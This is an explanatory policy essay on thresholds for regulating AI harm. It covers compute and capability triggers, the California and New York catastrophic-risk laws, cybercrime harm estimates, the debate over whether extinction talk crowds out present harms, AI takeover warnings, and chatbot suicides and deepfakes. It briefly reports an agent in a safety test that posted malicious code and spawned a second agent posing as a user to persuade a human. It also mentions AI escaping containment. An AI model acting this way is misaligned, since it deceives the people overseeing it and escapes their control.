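In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much computing, and imposed more extensive duties. Neither threshold specifies any kind or amount of harm.

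Companies preferred to set thresholds based on what a model can do. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies. Koessler and colleagues describe how, at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each company could decide what counted as severe, and the promise did not cover lesser harms.

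The resulting thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues quote three companies' policies on hacking. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating whole cyber operations "against reasonably hardened targets", while Google DeepMind's describes an outcome in which the model helps with attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had listed hacking as a possible danger without setting a threshold, and dropped the category in February 2026.

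Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Another group of thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 sets the trigger at double the normal rate of progress, measured over a year. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate, sustained for "several months". Anterola and colleagues show that if "several" means three, the two thresholds amount to the same extra progress: (2 − 1) × 12 and (5 − 1) × 3 both come to 12 months' worth. These thresholds measure the speed of research rather than harm, based on the reasonable fear that faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other danger.

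### How California and New York define a catastrophe

California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk has five elements:

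1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm is either death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or property damage or loss of "more than one billion dollars".
4. The harm arises "from a single incident involving a frontier model".
5. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

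The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The single-incident condition very probably applies to deaths as well as property damage. Grammatically, the words "arising from a single incident" could apply only to property damage, but the list of things the model must do is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading the list wouldn't apply to deaths either. The condition is easy to overlook, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* omit it from their summaries of the definition.

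The fifth element narrows the law as much as the death and damage thresholds do. If a criminal closely supervises a model while it attacks a hospital's network, the cyberattack clause does not apply, no matter how many patients die. The definition also does not cover a chatbot that gives 60 people fatally wrong medical advice, because bad advice is not on the list.

New York adopted almost the same definition. Its legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the first version with the replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026). The final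 penalty comes from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model | If it would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
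| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The final version's single-incident condition makes the threshold harder to meet, even though its lower casualty figure makes it look stricter. If a model acting alone stole $1 million from each of 1,000 companies, the $1 billion total would arguably have met the first definition. Under the final one, each theft counts separately and falls far below the $1 billion threshold.

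Meeting the definition does not stop a release in either state. Large developers must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but they choose their own capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that California penalises a developer for breaking its own plan rather than for missing a shared standard. Both states also require developers to report certain incidents. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

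By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer in the state's law. This yearly review covers the compute threshold but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the 50-casualty threshold. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting in 2028.

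Neither law was meant to cover every AI harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws address harms such as bias and discrimination. A law about disasters can reasonably leave such harms to other laws, as long as those laws cover the companies that build general-purpose models.

### The case for limiting risk directly

Koessler and colleagues reviewed company policies in 2024 and found that developers mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold chosen this way can be too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse the ability cannot get access to the model. Such thresholds can also be inconsistent, so that a company unknowingly tolerates far more risk from one ability than from another.

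A risk threshold avoids both problems because it accounts for probability and can measure every danger in one unit, such as expected deaths. It also lets a company look for cheaper or better safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can estimate the risks well. Past incidents provide little data. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. Poor estimates are a serious problem for rare disasters, but much less so for fraud or bad medical advice, which happen often enough to count. Koessler and colleagues want regulators and companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve their estimates of larger harms.

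A general-purpose model also has many indirect effects, so someone has to decide which ones count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on developers may be especially justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible. This is probably the best argument for the single-incident condition. People unfairly rejected by a hiring tool, for example, can hold the employer responsible. But the argument fails when a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, because no company in between can be held responsible for the many small harms.

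The scope of a threshold also affects how strict it should be. American rocket-launch rules once had separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. A rule that covers each incident separately doesn't limit the total, so overall harm can grow as long as no single incident is too large.

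Limits used in other industries are little help in choosing the number, because they can differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

AI experts have not settled the matter either. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to give their views in September and October 2024. Most belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements.

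They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when it crosses one. They also agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They disagreed about what else compute should be used for, how to justify particular thresholds, and how many levels there should be.

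The survey may overstate support for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked participants whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. Some participants raised doubts anyway.

### Adding up the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the harm that a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview could add to cybercrime. They calculated the added harm as in the voice-cloning example, from attempts, success rates and losses, and then adjusted it for how the developer releases the model:

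added harm = s × added harm with public access

Here s is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is 2 if anyone can download the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, s ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, whom vetting mostly keeps out, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

Anterola and colleagues started from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack and estimated how many more attempts AI would bring. The table shows three of the ten, for the case where the public has access to the model.

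| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7.2 million |
| All ten kinds | | | | $67.9 billion |

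About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Of the three in the table, only the infrastructure attack could pass $1 billion in a single incident, and it adds almost nothing to the expected harm.

The added harm depends heavily on how a model is released. The same model would add about $136 billion in harm a year with downloadable weights, $39 billion with public access and safety filters, and $320 million with access limited to vetted customers. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

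These figures are rough, as Anterola and colleagues admit. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including the split between common and sophisticated crimes, so the 73% is partly an assumption. The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from the simulated network attack, but another method in the same paper gives 8.4%. Using that rate would cut the ransomware row from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. Other choices make the estimate too low. The phishing row counts only extra attempts, but if AI also raised the success rate of existing attempts from 10% to 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

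The calculation also leaves out the harm AI could prevent by helping defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defensive AI offset 75% of the added harm from common crimes, $30.7 billion would remain. Public access would add less than $1 billion only if their central estimate were almost 70 times too high, or if AI helped defenders nearly as much as attackers. The second possibility deserves more study than it gets in the paper.

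Their lowest threshold for extra safeguards is met when a model can complete the whole 32-step attack at least occasionally, within a fixed limit on how much text it may process, and they do not propose using the dollar figure as a trigger. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method they chose, one success always satisfies this. A more practical problem is that ten attempts are too few to rule out a dangerous model, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

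### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

For cybercrime, researchers can observe attempts, successes and losses, and use them to correct bad estimates. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues treat the historical rate as effectively zero. All three terms in the formula are therefore expert guesses that nobody can check against events.

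Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Many measure knowledge, and models score so highly on some that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. An attacker also has to succeed at difficult physical work, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If, for illustration, planning has a 50% chance of success, laboratory work 2% and delivery 10%, the overall chance is 0.1%. Perfect planning advice would only double that. If AI raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 20%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 1%, and laboratory automation is beginning to make such help more plausible.

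Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole process. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from one model and 1.97 times as high with a later one, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The company judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the whole pattern may be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can describe what a biological threshold should measure but cannot yet say what its value should be.

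They also notice a gap between the laws and the companies' policies. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 casualties, while Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". A safeguard designed for Anthropic's threshold could miss an attack that easily meets SB 53's.

### A thousand separate deaths

A regulator's priorities can reverse depending on whether it measures harm by the largest single incident or by the total. Suppose a health chatbot has 500 million users, and its mistakes kill 1,000 of them a year in separate incidents. Another model has a 1% chance each year of escaping its developer's control and causing an accident that kills 60 people. A regulator that acts on any risk of more than 50 deaths in a single incident would act on the second model but not the chatbot. If it instead acted when expected deaths exceeded ten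 a year, it would act only on the chatbot.

| | Health chatbot | Model that could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the worst incident | 1 | 60 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| More than 50 deaths in one incident? | No | Yes |
| More than 10 expected deaths a year? | Yes | No |

The per-incident threshold would not cover the chatbot even if it killed a million people one at a time. The model that could escape would fall below the expected-harm threshold, although many people would want a regulator to look at it. A regulator who cares about both dangers needs both thresholds. Britain's 50-death limit for industrial sites also applied to single accidents, but the ALARP duty covered all smaller accidents.

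A very popular product will cross almost any fixed total of deaths, even if it is safe for each user. The chatbot's 1,000 deaths amount to a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year for each user, which is twice the upper limit of Britain's "broadly acceptable" band but far below the level Britain treats as intolerable. The chatbot might also prevent more deaths than it causes. A death total is therefore a better trigger for an investigation or extra safeguards than for a ban.

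The cause of scattered deaths is also harder to prove. After an explosion, officials know where to look. To link 1,000 deaths to a chatbot, they would need medical records and the company's logs, and they would have to account for some people who would have died anyway. A per-incident threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, but that doesn't justify failing to collect data on total deaths.

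### Discrimination, toxicity and economic harm

Some harms are not measured in deaths or dollars. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Raman and colleagues to set thresholds for toxicity (abusive or hateful output), deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, based on models of how each harm arises. Ziosi's team contrasts this with Yeung's argument, also from 2025, that translating such harms into the terms of risk management remains conceptually and practically difficult.

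The practical difficulty depends on the type of harm. A developer can count how often a model produces abuse, but has no agreed way to measure how much harm each instance does. Economic harm can be measured in dollars, but its causes are hard to separate. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a rule that would cover only direct effects, which would exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. They still warn against neglecting harms such as discrimination and disinformation just because these are harder to measure.

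Thresholds are conceptually harder to set for violations of rights, because multiplying probability by severity treats harms as amounts that can be added together and traded off against each other. Discrimination law does not generally allow this.

But regulators can set a trigger for discrimination without fully estimating the harm. Under a rule of thumb they adopted in 1978, American employment regulators generally treat a gap in selection rates as evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. For example, if a hiring tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is low enough to prompt a closer look. The employer can then try to show that the tool is related to the job.

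## 2023 to 2026: Does attention to extinction crowd out nearer harms?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Critics replied that talk of extinction would push aside the harms AI was already causing. Their complaint combines three claims:

1. Extinction talk draws public attention away from present harms.
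2. It draws money and legislation away from them.
3. It leads lawmakers to set triggers too high to catch warning signs, as California's 50-casualty threshold might.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Voters might worry mostly about deepfakes, for example, while their legislature writes laws only about bioweapons.

### The complaint about doomsday talk

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" did a disservice to people AI was already affecting. One of their examples was that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

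That June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both arguments are about money and influence, so surveys of public opinion can't settle them.

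In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, complained that science-fiction scenarios do not point towards realistic policy changes. Butterick nevertheless accepted that one part of those scenarios, AI hacking its way out of its container, was already happening.

The machine learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had long been a taboo subject among AI researchers, who feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

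### The case for putting extinction first

In *Big bang, low bar*, a direct reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The same conclusion follows from the rule p > F / (F + M). Price concluded that people who dismiss extinction risk have a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it, because a wrong dismissal would do far more harm than a wrong warning.

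Price also warned against trusting the estimates of people who want to go ahead. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers afterwards, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggested a risk no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Price called this limit very crude and did not specify whether it applies to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI.

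A standard objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Price replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. This reply can persuade only someone who trusts such estimates, which rest on judgment rather than a record of past cases.

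High stakes do not settle where the next billion dollars should go, because some problems are much harder to reduce than others. The expected number of lives a programme saves is:

lives saved = p × N × r

Here p is the probability of the harm, N is the number of deaths it would cause, and r is the share of the expected deaths that the programme prevents. The table compares two hypothetical programmes that cost the same. One aims to prevent extinction, and the other makes a health chatbot safer.

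| | Extinction programme | Chatbot programme |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm (p) | 1% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens (N) | 8 billion | 20,000 over 20 years |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 20,000 |
| Share prevented (r) | 0.01% | 50% |
| Expected lives saved | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Extinction risk accounts for 4,000 times as many expected deaths as chatbots do, but the chatbot programme still saves more people. If the extinction programme prevented 0.1% of the expected deaths instead, it would save 80,000 lives. If it prevented 0.001%, it would save 800. Nobody can check which figure is right, while a regulator could count chatbot deaths before and after the change. People who give weight to future generations would also count many more lives as lost to extinction. If extinction prevented a trillion future lives, the extinction programme would save more lives than the chatbot programme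 even at 0.001%.

This calculation is for dividing a budget, not for setting triggers. A large M lowers the probability needed to act on extinction, but it doesn't change the probability needed to act on fraud or discrimination, which have their own F and M. The stakes of extinction are therefore no reason to raise the threshold for other harms, unless the same few inspectors have to handle both. Price wanted regulators to deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

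### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In June, participants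 rated all three.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The distraction claim predicts negative numbers, but only one of the six is negative. That drop in perceived impact just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June study. The two impact results average to a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very weak distraction even if it were real. The extinction headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but in every group in the June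 study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that people do not care less about bias or job losses in the few minutes after reading about extinction. The experiments could not show the effects of years of such coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could express concern about all of them, but a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off.

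Other research suggests that extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention enough to crowd out nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. People became more concerned about AI when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited the experiments as support for its broader argument that concern about one AI danger usually increases concern about others. The data don't support a claim that broad. In February, extinction headlines clearly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, but the June results were too weak to confirm the effect.

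### Money, laws and warning signs

Hoes and Gilardi tested only the claim about public attention. Legislators and donors might behave quite differently from people answering an online survey.

The legislative record does not show present harms disappearing from the agenda. The EU finished negotiating the AI Act in December 2023, after a year of extinction warnings, and the Act still covers everyday uses such as hiring. In 2023 President Biden also ordered agencies to address AI discrimination in housing and employment, though President Trump later revoked the order. Most American state AI laws also deal with such harms.

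The EU's 2026 delay to its high-risk rules looks more like crowding out, because the duties for general-purpose models remained in force. But the European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were not ready, and the same amendments added bans aimed at present harms. None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed stronger discrimination laws or given AI less attention.

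The harms that concern the two agendas also share a cause. Kolt (2024) argued that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. This argument applies both to a biased hiring tool and to a model that helps someone build a weapon, so a law that makes developers pay for harm could reduce both dangers.

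There is much less evidence about funding. A funder's plans can be hard to classify as addressing either extinction or nearer harms. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, for example, describes support for protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and for cyber defences at organisations that cannot easily afford them. Clean air would help against both an engineered pandemic and winter flu. A proper test would compare grants for work on present harms before and after 2023, adjusting for the large increase in money going into AI over the same period.

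The claim about triggers has better support, although extinction talk may not be to blame. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control has good reason to want early notice of small incidents. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned of an AI takeover and cited an incident that apparently killed nobody. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an Anthropic agent had posted malicious code during a safety test, then created a second agent that posed as a user to help persuade a human to accept the code.

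A law triggered only by 50 casualties would miss that kind of warning. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that state laws may be ill-equipped for break-ins like those of 2026, and that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits. High thresholds therefore also poorly serve people worried about extinction.

### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

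Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that everyday harms can lead to existential catastrophe, although the crowding-out debate usually treats extinction and everyday harm as separate problems. In this literature, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes it through a sudden, large-scale event. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

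Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have hacked huge numbers of household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then hit power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

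The important step in the argument is that harms interact. An attack that a healthy society could survive does much more damage if people don't believe official announcements and governments don't trust each other. If that is right, regulators who ignore deepfakes and fraud because they are not catastrophic are also neglecting harms that could contribute to a catastrophe.

The story supports less than it first appears to, because its turning point is a set of simultaneous attacks on power grids across three continents, which would easily pass a billion-dollar damage threshold. Some of the background dangers, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, could also be catastrophic by themselves. The accumulated harms explain why society fails to recover, but the story gives no reason to think they would destroy society without a major shock.

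The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the hardest part to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but it also showed that countries can recover from one, so it is weak evidence for permanent collapse.

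Harms accumulate only when they do damage faster than society repairs it. Suppose a country's ability to absorb shocks starts at 100 points, AI harms remove 6 points a year, and repairs restore 4. After 21 years it has 58 points left, so a 60-point shock that it could have survived at the start would overwhelm it. If repairs restored 6 points a year, it would stay at 100. A regulator who took this seriously would check whether damage was outpacing repair, for instance by tracking how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, even if each attack was small.

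Nobody has a single measure of resilience like the one in that example. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work, and proposes simulations and a network of monitors that share data across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, but there is no reliable estimate of either route's probability, and uncertainty about both does not make them equally likely.

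*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A recession, a public backlash or a serious regulator could break that pattern.

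A more modest version of the argument, which does not depend on a link to extinction, is easier to support. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repeated everyday use of AI without any single event clearly breaking a rule, and that such harm gets less attention because it is harder to see. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam is harmed whether or not scams weaken civilisation, so a trigger for fraud should not require proof that they do.

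### A takeover warning and the case for resilience

In September 2026, Christiano warned of a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described this as a change of view, because Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

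Christiano went further in a series of lectures in Toronto that November, predicting a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes the definition: AI systems would be "calling the shots" in pursuit of their own goals, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

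A week later, on a podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano estimated the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a careful company slowed down, a rival could steal its work and get ahead. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share this view.

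In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They want society to invest in resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and recover, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on anticipated harms, restricts companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They say that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands would require ever tighter controls, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They would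 rather governments help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

They point out that defenders have coped with new tools before. For years, programs that anyone can download have found software flaws far faster than unaided people can. Defenders could use these programs too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so the tools strengthened security. The transition was rough, and they concede that earlier government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the damage.

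The table shows the triggers that each position implies.

| | Christiano | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that should prompt action | Fast progress at companies with weak security | Demonstrated harm, or weak defences in places such as hospitals and power grids |
| Who must act | AI developers | Governments and many other organisations |
| Main duty | Pause work on algorithms until security improves | Fix weaknesses, screen DNA orders, prepare to recover |
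| Case for restricting developers | Strong enough now | Needs to meet a high bar |

A trigger based on deaths would be useless against the takeover Christiano describes, because nobody could act on it once it was met. Better-defended hospitals might make a takeover harder, but they would not solve that problem. The resilience approach therefore depends on humans staying in control long enough to respond to the first failures.

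A pause could be worthwhile even if Christiano is too pessimistic. If it cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and a takeover killed one person in ten, it would save 8 million lives in expectation. A hundredth of that reduction would still save 80,000. A government would have to weigh this against the lost benefits of faster progress, including medical advances, and the chance that a pause would achieve nothing because developers elsewhere ignored it.

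The two sides also read recent progress differently. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work, and they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, so the maths results don't settle whether AI can run its own research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, and a clear success would be a strong reason to move towards Christiano's position.

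Christiano disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about a pause, but both positions support low triggers for gathering information. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano doubts that current governance is mature enough "to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". Kapoor and colleagues want to measure AI's ability to automate AI research because such measurements could give early warning of wider effects. A government could require developers to report these measurements and small incidents without first deciding whether Christiano's 10% estimate is right.

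## 2024 to 2026: Chatbot and deepfake harms that spread below the catastrophe line

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. American regulators began a formal study of such chatbots 19 months later. At the end of 2025, people started using another chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation within about two weeks. Neither harm would meet a trigger set at 50 casualties in a single incident. Officials dealt with both mostly through older consumer, privacy and online content laws.

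### The first deaths and the first inquiry

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, discovered his relationship with the chatbot only after he died, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In October 2024 she sued Character.AI's developer and Google, which had invested in it. Setzer's death followed earlier warnings. A Belgian man died by suicide in March 2023 after a six-week exchange with a chatbot on another app, and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died in November 2023 after confiding in characters on Character.AI.

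Italy's data protection authority acted before any of these deaths, and sooner than American officials did. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people.

| Date | Action | What prompted it | Months after Setzer's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Her son's death | 8 |
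| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | Concern about children | 19 |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | Garcia's lawsuit, according to the bill's author | 20 |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Alleged harm to users | 28 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Alleged false claims of safety | 32 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. In September 2025 it asked Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies how they tested chatbots for harm to children, made money from engagement and enforced age limits (FTC, 2025). Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study, as DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes. Sixteen days before the FTC announced the inquiry, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI over his death, but the announcement mentioned no particular case.

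The trigger for this inquiry was very low. The FTC used a power to conduct studies with "no specific law enforcement purpose", so it didn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The EPA, by contrast, needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests on a chemical. But an FTC study of this kind does not oblige a company to change its product.

### California's companion chatbot law

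State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and worked with her on the text. The governor signed it that October (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes duties on chatbot operators without requiring proof that their chatbots are dangerous. Every operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

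The law applies to chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, but the final definition does not depend on marketing. It exempts business and productivity bots only if people use them for nothing else, so it probably covers ChatGPT.

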